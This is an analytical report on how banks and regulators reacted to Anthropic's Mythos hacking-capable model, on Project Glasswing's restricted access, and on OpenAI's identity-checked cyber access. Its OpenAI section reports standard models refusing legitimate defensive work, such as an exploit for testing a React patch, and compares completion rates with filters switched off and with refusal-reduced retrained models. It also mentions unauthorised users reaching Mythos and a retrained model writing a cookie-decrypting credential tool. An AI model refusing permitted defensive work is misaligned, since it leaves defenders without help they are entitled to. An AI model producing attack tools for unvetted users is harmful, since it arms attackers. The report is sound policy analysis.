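Most details of the meeting come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Bessent and Powell arranged it at short notice and summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, couldn't attend.

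The same sources said the two officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. Some of the sources took Powell's presence as a sign of concern about the whole financial system. The sources also said the meeting was unrelated to the government's legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent "went through the cyber risks" with them (Reuters, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Hassett also told Fox that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". His account makes the limited release sound like an arrangement with the government, whereas Anthropic had presented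 it as its own decision.

Solomon, who attended, also discussed the meeting with analysts on 13 April. He said the bank chiefs were in Washington for a regular meeting of their trade group, which had visited the Treasury about cyber risk before, according to Banking Dive. Officials and a participant have therefore confirmed that the meeting happened and what it was about. The rest of the guest list and the short notice depend on unnamed sources, although Hassett did speak of "a sense of urgency".

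The meeting shows that senior officials took Anthropic's claims seriously, but it isn't independent evidence that the claims were right. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, so at least some of the alarm probably came from the company. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples was specifically about a financial institution. The closest was a browser attack in which a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

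### Why banks are a special case

Banks have a lot of old technology, including systems that suppliers no longer fix but that may still keep accounts or move money every day. Banks also have to test each patch before installing it, because a bad patch, like an attack, can stop payments. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, said in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that if too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank must either leave known flaws open or test less and risk causing an outage itself.

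Banks also depend on one another more than most businesses do. A supermarket may gain customers when a rival's tills stop working, but a bank that stops paying leaves other banks short of money they were expecting. The IMF and the ESRB both feared that a software flaw could grow into a financial crisis, in roughly this way:

1. Many banks use the same software or the same cloud company, so a single flaw exposes all of them.
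2. Attackers exploit it at several banks at about the same time, or bring down the supplier.
3. Payments stop, and firms and banks that were counting on the money run short of cash.
4. Customers can't tell which banks are safe, so they start withdrawing money from healthy ones too.
5. Banks sell investments in a hurry to raise cash. Prices fall, and other banks that own the same investments lose money.

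By the fourth step, the crisis no longer depends on the flaw, so patching it won't end the crisis. Regulators make banks hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks, but that capital can't restart a payment system.

The argument is plausible, but it requires many things to go wrong in succession. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 disrupted banks around the world at the same time, and no financial crisis followed. An attacker could do more damage than an accident by destroying records or striking again during repairs. In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), the IMF itself said the danger was still limited because few people had the most capable models and because banks' private software is harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to weaken quickly.

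### Jamie Dimon's warnings

Dimon missed the Treasury meeting but spoke about Mythos repeatedly over the next three months, first on JPMorgan's April earnings call. He said there that the model "does create additional vulnerabilities", though strictly speaking it finds vulnerabilities that already exist. He thought banks were "rather well protected" but that this "doesn't mean everything that banks rely on is that well protected", according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*. His remark fits the contagion argument, since an attacker who can't get into JPMorgan may still get into a company the bank needs.

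On 28 April an interviewer in Oslo asked Jamie Dimon for his top concerns, and he answered "Cyber". For years he had named "geopolitics" as the greatest risk to the world economy, as Pringle (2026) pointed out in *For years, the risk Jamie Dimon was most concerned about was geopolitics*. A week after the interview, he appeared beside Dario Amodei at an Anthropic event in New York and called the danger "very high risk" but also "a temporary thing". Banking Dive reported the second remark, but American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* left it out. Dimon had already said in April that AI had made the bank's job harder, so his view had changed less than American Banker suggested when it wrote that he had played the danger down that month.

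Dimon estimated that day that JPMorgan could probably deal with the flaws in its own applications in "a year or so". On the same stage, Amodei guessed that other American AI companies were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind. If both men were right, JPMorgan, the largest bank in the United States, would still be repairing its own programs when several other developers had models as good as Mythos. Most other banks would presumably need longer, since JPMorgan had early access and a very large security budget.

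Dimon had reason to be polite to Anthropic because his bank was one of its partners, but a bank's chief executive gains little by announcing that his own programs need a year of repairs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* that Dimon also said banks used to have a week or two to install a patch and that people now wanted it done in "like minutes".

In July he went much further, saying at a conference in Pennsylvania that giving the public access to Mythos would be like giving "ballistic missiles to individuals", though he added that the government was now on top of the issue (Quartz, 2026). The comparison leaves out the model's defensive use, which was why JPMorgan had access to it.

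### From London to Frankfurt

Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed Mythos with bank executives on 10 April. Four days later Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world", and urged regulators to work out quickly what it meant, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). The law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences.

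The British industry sounded more confident. On 22 April a group of banks, regulators and the government's cybersecurity centre met to discuss the new models. Its chairs, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, said the financial industry "is prepared", Insurance Journal (2026) reported. They had reached that conclusion in only two weeks, about a model that most British banks had not been able to try.

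The FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May. They wrote that the best models could already do more than a skilled human practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They added that firms that had neglected basic security would become "progressively more exposed".

Opinion in Germany was divided too. Christian Sewing, head of Deutsche Bank, said on behalf of the country's banking association on 20 April that Mythos was no cause for panic, according to Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026). The association set up a working group, mainly to advise smaller banks. Mark Branson, head of the financial regulator BaFin, sounded more worried in May. He warned that new models would exploit flaws "ever more rapidly" and called security spending urgent, according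 to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station that carries Reuters stories.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, gave the most detailed account of what Mythos had changed. In *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview the ECB published on 13 May, its supervisory vice-chair Frank Elderson called the model a "game-changer". He said it could find and exploit flaws at a new speed and scale and combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. He added that it could work backwards from a patch to an exploit within hours, a task that had taken people weeks.

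Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, warned in April that the international monetary system was unprepared for AI-driven cyberattacks, according to OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026). In May the IMF added that attackers might concentrate on poorer countries, where banks and governments have less money for defence. By July the ECB was also discussing the problem with the G7 and directing banks to advice from Singapore's national cybersecurity agency.

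### Banks with access and banks without

JPMorgan was the only bank among the launch partners, which Anthropic chose for the importance of their software and systems. Goldman Sachs had Mythos by 13 April, and other large American banks followed. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by mid-May the banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Europe, said British banks would soon be able to test it under strict controls, according to IT Brief UK.

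Banks in the euro area waited longer. In April, sources told Reuters that these banks would get the model soon, but Canepa reported on 7 July that they were still excluded. By then the American government had told Anthropic to block access for foreign nationals on security grounds, according to TechRadar's *'You're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos'*. In the United States, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said that "banks of all sizes" had raised concerns about access.

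Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued on grounds of fair competition that all relevant institutions should have the technology, though he also wanted to prevent its misuse (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Becker reported that Nagel's colleague Michael Theurer wanted European governments to officially ask Washington for the technology.

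Banks without Mythos can still benefit when somebody else uses it to find a flaw in a common operating system, because the maker issues a patch that every bank can install. Kolja Gabriel of the German banking association expected a series of such updates, according to Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). Lack of access is a greater disadvantage for programs that a bank wrote itself, because nobody outside the bank will find and fix their flaws. Elderson told banks to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had, and said that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction".

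The ESRB warned that in a system this connected, the weakest bank can endanger the rest, and that the weakest banks are usually those with the least money and the fewest specialists. This is a stronger argument for wide access than fairness. A giant like JPMorgan could fix every flaw in its own systems and still suffer in a panic that began at a small bank. The failure of a giant would do far more damage, which is a reasonable argument for giving the largest banks access first. It doesn't justify a long gap between the first banks and the last.

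The ESRB wanted European institutions to get access to advanced models, but it listed dependence on a few AI companies among the dangers. If most banks defended themselves with the same two or three models, a failure at one of those companies could weaken many banks at once.

### Whether regulators chose the wrong risk

Arguably, regulators paid too much attention to Mythos. If a bank has lost track of which software it runs, or leaves an outdated server open to the internet, an ordinary criminal can get in without advanced AI. On this view, these old weaknesses are the real danger, and a new model is mainly a distraction from them. Experts who spoke to Central Banking for *Busting Mythos* stressed such basic security. Solomon told analysts that there was "nothing new" in the bank chiefs' focus on cyber risk. The attention also burdens banks, and Dimon complained in May of "eight regulators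 asking us the same damn questions every day".

Regulators accepted much of this. The British authorities added a note saying that their May statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to bank chief executives on 7 July that the new models did not bring "entirely new risks". In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), she told them to fix weaknesses that ECB inspectors had already found, including some from a 2024 test of banks' cyber defences.

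Regulators reply that speed changes what counts as good basic security. Patching systems once a month was a tolerable risk when attackers needed weeks to build an exploit, but it is a much larger one if they need hours. Buch also described the change as long-term and not "tied to any single tool", so banks would have the same work to do if Anthropic had never built Mythos. Banks should probably take the measures the critics recommend, at the pace the regulators want.

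Faster patching can also cause problems. Elderson wanted banks to fix even minor flaws "right away", because models could now combine them. Six weeks later, the ESRB warned that a large number of patches could force banks to cut back on testing. In July, Buch told banks to start with systems that face the internet and to check whether they had enough staff to install many more patches.

### What supervisors have required since

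The ECB made the firmest demand. Buch gave the euro area's largest banks until 31 October 2026 to submit a plan with specific measures, a timetable and the names of the people responsible. The plans had to cover faster patching, better detection of intruders, checks on outside suppliers and the slower job of replacing old systems. Banks also had to prepare for attackers who get past their outer defences. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to the following February.

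BaFin created a new division for targeted inspections at financial firms (Sims, *Germany’s finance watchdog BaFin to increase IT inspections amid AI risks*). At the end of July, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities warned in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) that AI tools could exploit shared infrastructure and single points of failure.

American regulators were slower to write rules. Bowman said in the spring that the Federal Reserve would consider how to supervise banks' use of Mythos as the Fed learned more. The Fed and two other agencies had recently clarified that their existing guidance on bank models, such as those that estimate losses, does not apply to generative AI. Canepa described the Fed and the Bank of England as taking a softer tone than the ECB in July.

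The feared attack on a bank had not happened by the middle of that month. *JP Morgan CEO Warns of AI Model Mythos Posing Major Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), an entry in the public record of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, states that no harm had occurred. This is fairly weak evidence, because an AI program wrote the summary from news reports. A bank may also never learn which tools an intruder used, or may prefer not to say.

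The Japanese banks that went offline over the PHP flaws in October did so themselves, before any attack was known to have worked there.

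## The case for giving the model to a few chosen organisations

The European banks that spent the spring asking for Mythos Preview were up against a deliberate choice. Anthropic expected other developers to build models just as good at hacking, and feared that some would be careless about who used them. It wanted the makers of the most widely used software to go first, for roughly these reasons:

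1. Models like Mythos Preview will soon spread, whatever Anthropic does.
2. No company, including Anthropic, has safeguards strong enough to stop the public from misusing such a model.
3. A few organisations maintain software that nearly everyone depends on, so when they fix a flaw they protect billions of people.
4. Those organisations should therefore get the model first, and fix what they can before attackers have anything similar.

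Anthropic used "safeguards" to mean systems that detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs. They are hard to build for security work because attackers and defenders use the same hacking skills. The company planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and hoped eventually to let everyone use models as capable as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's estimates of how long the head start would last varied. In April it estimated that others would release similar models more widely in about 18 months, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a republished New York Times article. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. A shorter head start makes it more important to begin with organisations that can fix a lot quickly, and leaves less time to give others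 access.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch. Seven make the operating systems, browsers, chips, network equipment or cloud services that most computing relies on: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks came from the security industry, JPMorgan Chase from banking and the Linux Foundation from open source. Anthropic described the other members only as organisations that build or maintain critical software.

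Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, and stage practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and $125 per million output tokens. That was about five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

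Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security. It sent $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used free programs. Volunteer maintainers could apply for access to the model through a separate Anthropic scheme for open source.

Anthropic wanted the whole industry to learn from the work, so it promised a public report within 90 days and asked members to share what they learned "to the extent they're able". The confidentiality agreements members had signed limited this at first, but Anthropic later loosened them so that members could pass on important findings. A spokeswoman said the partners themselves had originally asked for the agreements, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

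Press reports gave different membership figures, partly because some journalists counted the eleven named partners among the "more than 40" organisations and others added them. Anthropic described the 40 as additional in its announcement, which makes a total of slightly more than 50. In later updates it referred to "approximately 50 partners" and "roughly 50 initial partners". On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200.

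### Why supporters preferred a small group

The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction even though he would not get the model himself. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified this time. He had checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and found the recent fix among 27-year-old lines of code. He had also noticed respected maintainers saying that AI-written bug reports had suddenly become good. He called giving trusted teams extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

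The best argument for a small group is that most organisations can't fix the software they use. A hospital that used Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw in Windows would have to report it to Microsoft and wait for a patch, so Microsoft might as well have the model first. Anthropic applied this reasoning when it chose the June members. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

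A small group is also easier to supervise. More accounts give criminals more to steal and employees more to misuse, and Anthropic can check the security of 50 organisations far more thoroughly than the security of 50,000 individuals. The company told the New York Times that governments and businesses had bombarded it with requests, and that some might be less able than others to evaluate the model safely. It required each of the June members to meet security standards before getting access. Jonny Scott, head of cyber advisory at Phoenix Software, made a similar case for closed access in *Why Anthropic’s closed approach may be safer than OpenAI’s* (2026).

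This second argument is weaker than it looks. Having fewer members probably means fewer ways in, but it can't be relied on to keep unauthorised users out. 50 organisations may have thousands of employees and contractors between them, and unauthorised users reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

### Whether Anthropic should be the one to choose

In an essay, Bruce Schneier and David Lie agreed that it was "sensible" to start with the largest software makers, but they objected that a private firm was deciding whose infrastructure to defend first. They wrote that Anthropic would inevitably miss things, and that the people who suffered when a hospital or power grid failed would have had no say in the decision.

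Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected to how Anthropic chose members. He told the New York Times that a company could now restrict access to the most advanced AI by criteria that were "opaque and unappealable". He had a point about the opacity, because nobody outside could check whether the unnamed members deserved their places. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accused both Anthropic and the American government of restricting access too heavily.

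Anthropic partly agreed. It called Glasswing a starting point and suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over the work. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a newsletter essay, calls the project the most robust attempt so far by an AI company to govern itself, but also discusses the fear that such companies are taking over the powers of the state.

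A better reply is that Anthropic could not avoid deciding, since releasing the model to everyone or to no one would also have been a private company's decision. No public body was ready to choose the organisations in April, and waiting for one would have used up some of the head start. This justifies Anthropic choosing them in the first few weeks much better than it justifies keeping the criteria vague for months.

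Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, funded access for academics, and figures on how often the model raised false alarms. They weren't asking for a general release. Anthropic could have done most of this without changing which organisations got the model first, and in May it published some figures on false alarms.

### Small firms, volunteers and hospitals

IAPS complained that most of the known beneficiaries were large commercial technology companies. The $100 million in credits was 25 times the cash given to open-source groups. Anthropic had not published a full list of members, so outsiders could not tell how much of the credit reached volunteers. Small security companies without the model also had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had it.

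Small firms get Microsoft's patches too, but a dentist's office may also use a booking program from a tiny supplier unknown to anyone at Glasswing. For software like that, Anthropic offered business customers Claude Security, a scanning product built on its publicly available models, and shared its own search tools with qualified security teams that asked. It admitted that the public models couldn't find the most sophisticated flaws or exploit them as well as Mythos Preview could.

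The project was also supposed to help volunteer software maintainers. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, argued that the best security tools had always been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and that maintainers would now get them for free (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). He was not neutral, since his foundation was a partner in the project and handled part of the donations.

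Curl's experience doesn't fit his description very well, because its maintainers were offered access, accepted, and never received it. In *On curl and Mythos* (2026), a developer found this "wild" for such an important project and worried that access would be uneven. The usual answer is that maintainers don't need the model if someone else runs it and sends them the results, as happened at curl. Anthropic did the same for more than 1,000 open-source projects. But maintainers who depend on such scans can't rerun them after changing their code, and other people decide how fast the reports arrive.

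IAPS doubted that independent researchers would fill the gap. Few would spend thousands of dollars on computing to find flaws in a project that offers little or no reward, when criminals and governments pay well for the same information.

Much of the equipment in hospitals, water companies and power stations runs on operational technology, the systems that control physical machinery such as pumps and turbines. IAPS pointed out that leading makers of this equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, appeared to be missing from Glasswing. It proposed a second Glasswing just for operational technology, led by America's national laboratories.

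Schneier and Lie expected Mythos Preview to be weakest on this kind of specialised software, because little of it was in the training data. They argued that an attacker who knew the equipment well could compensate, so specialist defenders needed the model too. Mythos Preview may have been better at this than they expected. According to IAPS, it failed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial plant in April, but Anthropic reported on 22 May that it had completed both of AISI's simulated networks.

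Anthropic answered the complaint in June, when it added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications to Glasswing. That should help with finding flaws, but it does much less for the hospitals and utilities that have to install the fixes. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run operational technology, in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. Nearly half said they had too few people or too little expertise, and almost as many were worried about shutting equipment down.

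### Governments outside the United States

Britain was the only other country with access in April, through AISI. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times by 22 April without agreeing on how to share the model. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, had met Anthropic's staff in San Francisco and learned something about how Mythos worked, but her agency couldn't use it. China had no access either, although many Chinese banks and energy companies ran software in which the model had found flaws.

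Anthropic's relations with the EU got worse before they improved. The company turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then said that the EU would "ensure" it received access, if needed, once it gained new enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, however, argued that the EU could not use its AI law to compel an American company to share a model.

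In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the former Commission official Paul Timmers warned that selective distribution created a "bottleneck" that could affect Europe's control over its own technology. The bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral had started work on a European alternative. In late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco, and that weekend Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing, though the conditions were still to be agreed.

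Japan got access more easily. Its government was negotiating for it in early May and had ordered a review of its cybersecurity strategy, according to the OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026). On 2 June the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the government and several Japanese financial institutions were among the new members, as Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reports.

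By Anthropic's reasoning, an agency like ENISA had a fairly weak claim to access, because it doesn't maintain software that hundreds of millions of people run. It could test the model and warn others, but the companies that wrote the code would still have to fix it. European officials had a stronger case based on accountability, because they were responsible for protecting hospitals and banks but had to rely largely on a foreign company's account of the danger.

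Anthropic also had some reason to be careful about giving governments access, since they attack computers as well as defend them. Its engineers were reportedly helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European governments might reasonably have wondered why the company trusted the NSA before it trusted them.

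### The White House objects to expansion

Access was uneven within the American government too. The NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly trying the model. But according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), CISA, the agency that helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, didn't have it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and other officials were negotiating on behalf of the civilian agencies.

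Dario Amodei went to the White House on 17 April for a meeting that the administration called "productive and constructive", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports. Less than two weeks later, the administration told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use.

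David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, was among those who believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new members with the government (Axios, 2026, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*).

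The two reasons lead to different policies. If misuse is the problem, the government should want strict checks on every new member. A shortage of computing power would mean that someone has to wait for access, and the White House evidently didn't want to be the one waiting. That same week, it was drafting an order that would let more agencies use Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's label.

*The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, an essay from May, questions whether the White House had the legal authority to block the expansion, though its author agreed that defenders needed a head start. The White House's objection didn't last. On 2 June Anthropic announced 150 new members, twice the number the White House had opposed, and credited several weeks of close work with the government and others. CISA got full access shortly afterwards, but without clear instructions from the White House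 on how to use it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the administration changed course again and banned foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company suspended both for everyone. The government restored access for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the ban on 30 June. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA started testing Mythos 5 only around September, when a newer version was already out that the agency didn't have.

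Chatham House, a British think tank, thought the policy changes were bad for security and left allies less able to prepare for a shared crisis. The changes also weaken the argument for having the American government, rather than Anthropic, choose who gets the model. Anthropic's criteria were vague, but it hadn't cut off every member overnight.

Anthropic always meant the group to grow. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. On 6 October it announced that it would move each Glasswing member into one of three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, to which any security team could apply.

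## The case for access by identity check

Anthropic opened its new tiers to applications from any security team in October, but OpenAI had been running a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, since 5 February. OpenAI thought the danger depended on the user as well as the model, so it wanted to check applicants and monitor their use of the model instead of choosing a few partners and making everyone else wait.

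### Why OpenAI wanted to check users

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. Since the wording doesn't show which, OpenAI looked for evidence about the person, starting with a verified identity.

In April OpenAI added an argument about fairness, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, like the know-your-customer checks that banks run on new account holders, and planned to automate more of the decisions over time. A small company that met the criteria should get access on the same terms as a large one. Fouad Matin made a similar point when he said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers". He also told reporters that "every single team" needed to be able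 to secure its systems, according to Axios. He seemed to have Project Glasswing in mind, where Anthropic chose the participants.

Both companies wanted defenders to get access first, but they differed over which defenders. Anthropic chose the makers of widely used software, which works well when one company can fix a flaw for everyone.

But a lot of security work is specific to one organisation, such as checking the programs it wrote, studying a suspicious file found on its network, and working out what an intruder did there. Thousands of organisations need to do this work, and giving a model to 50 of them leaves most of it undone. This is probably the best argument for broad access, and it doesn't depend on fairness.

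OpenAI also saw no reason to wait for a future model to cross a danger threshold before acting, because people were already getting existing models to hack more skillfully by giving them better tools and more computing time.

### How people got in

Individuals, companies and researchers had separate routes into the program by May, according to Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*. Together with OpenAI's own posts, his guide gives roughly these steps:

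1. An individual verifies their identity online. Willison reported that this meant submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes.
2. A company asks for access through its OpenAI representative, and approval covers the whole team.
3. Approved users get a model that OpenAI already sells, with fewer refusals of security work. In May that model was GPT-5.5.
4. People who still run into refusals can ask for the most permissive model. In April they had to fill in another form and give more evidence that they were defenders. By May Vaughan described this tier as invitation-only.

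The third step allowed most everyday defensive work, including looking for flaws in code, analysing malicious software, reverse-engineering compiled programs and checking that a patch worked. OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords, hide inside a network, install malicious software or attack somebody else's systems. The most permissive model was for people whose job is to test defences by breaking in with the owner's permission.

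OpenAI also warned that it might restrict these models where it couldn't see what users were doing. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no copy of their requests. Others reach the models through another company's platform, so OpenAI may not know who is asking or why.

The restriction is awkward for defenders because a company studying an unfixed flaw in its own product has a very good reason to keep a description of it off someone else's servers. The problem of access through outside platforms proved easier to solve. By August, eligible customers could use OpenAI's cyber tiers through Amazon's Bedrock service, with stronger identity checks and monitoring for the more permissive tier, as HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026) describes.

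### What the models had been refusing

Defenders often need a working exploit for a flaw that is already public, because trying it is the surest way to check whether a patch worked. In May OpenAI published an example in which a user asked for an exploit and a document explaining it. The exploit was for a flaw in part of React, a popular tool for building websites, that had let attackers run their own commands on a web server.

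Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write the exploit. It offered safer help, including a program to check which version of React a server was running. Such a check is useful, but it can't show that the attack now fails. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

OpenAI picked that example itself, but many defenders were facing high refusal rates in the leading models from several companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

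Automated filters outside the model block some requests, and the model itself has learned in training to refuse others. OpenAI can switch the filters off for an approved user, but changing what the model learned takes more training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports each layer's effect on a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model of the time, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

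For this kind of work, passing the identity check made almost no difference unless it gave users access to a retrained model. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was retrained, completed only 57.3% of the same requests, and security researchers had complained that it kept refusing.

One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a program that gets around the password store on Apple computers and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote it. Such a program is useful both to thieves and to testers who imitate them, so by this point preventing misuse depended almost entirely on OpenAI having given access to the right people.

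### A "High" rating and a wide release

OpenAI sounded much calmer than Anthropic in April. It said its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough to release its current models broadly, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for the stronger models it was about to release.

Yet OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 "High" for cybersecurity, one level below the top rating, "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes an existing obstacle to large-scale hacking. Such a model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice automatically.

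OpenAI wasn't sure that GPT-5.4 could do either. It had tested the model on professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and simulated networks, and GPT-5.4 reached OpenAI's warning level on all three. The company therefore could not rule out that the model was High, and treated it as High. On the simulated networks, the model succeeded at least once in 11 of 15 scenarios. One of the four it failed required it to avoid setting off the network's detection system. OpenAI cautioned that well-defended real networks would be harder.

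OpenAI had been just as careful in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman called the company's first model to reach High. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026).

The rating and the reassurance are compatible because the rating is about what the model might do without safeguards, while the reassurance is about the model with filters, monitoring and trained refusals in place. There is less public evidence for the reassurance, though. OpenAI made its case in an internal report and published only a summary, since the details might help attackers. An internal panel found the safeguards good enough, but outsiders could not fully check its reasoning.

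The reassurance also didn't cover GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI said that such models needed "more restrictive deployments", so the two companies disagreed less than it seemed. OpenAI was defending the wide release of a model that people had been using since March, but like Anthropic, it was cautious about releasing a more permissive one.

### What practitioners thought

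Willison found the April announcement "difficult to follow". OpenAI emphasized its self-service identity check, but anyone who wanted the best tools had to apply separately through a Google form. He wrote that this didn't feel "particularly different" from Project Glasswing.

He had a point. OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.4-Cyber to a few hundred users first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. Two days later, OpenAI named 17 organisations that had joined Trusted Access. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. They seem similar to the organisations Anthropic picked.

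People outside Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview at all, but someone OpenAI turned down for GPT-5.4-Cyber could still pass the ID check and get fewer refusals from an ordinary model. That was probably enough for reviewing code or studying malicious software.

OpenAI also supported some specialists that might not have been on a list of critical software makers. It had promised $10 million in credits for defensive work and named the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as early recipients. Calif's later work on the PHP flaws is good evidence that useful defenders exist well outside the largest companies. It is weaker evidence for identity checks, because OpenAI chose who received the credits.

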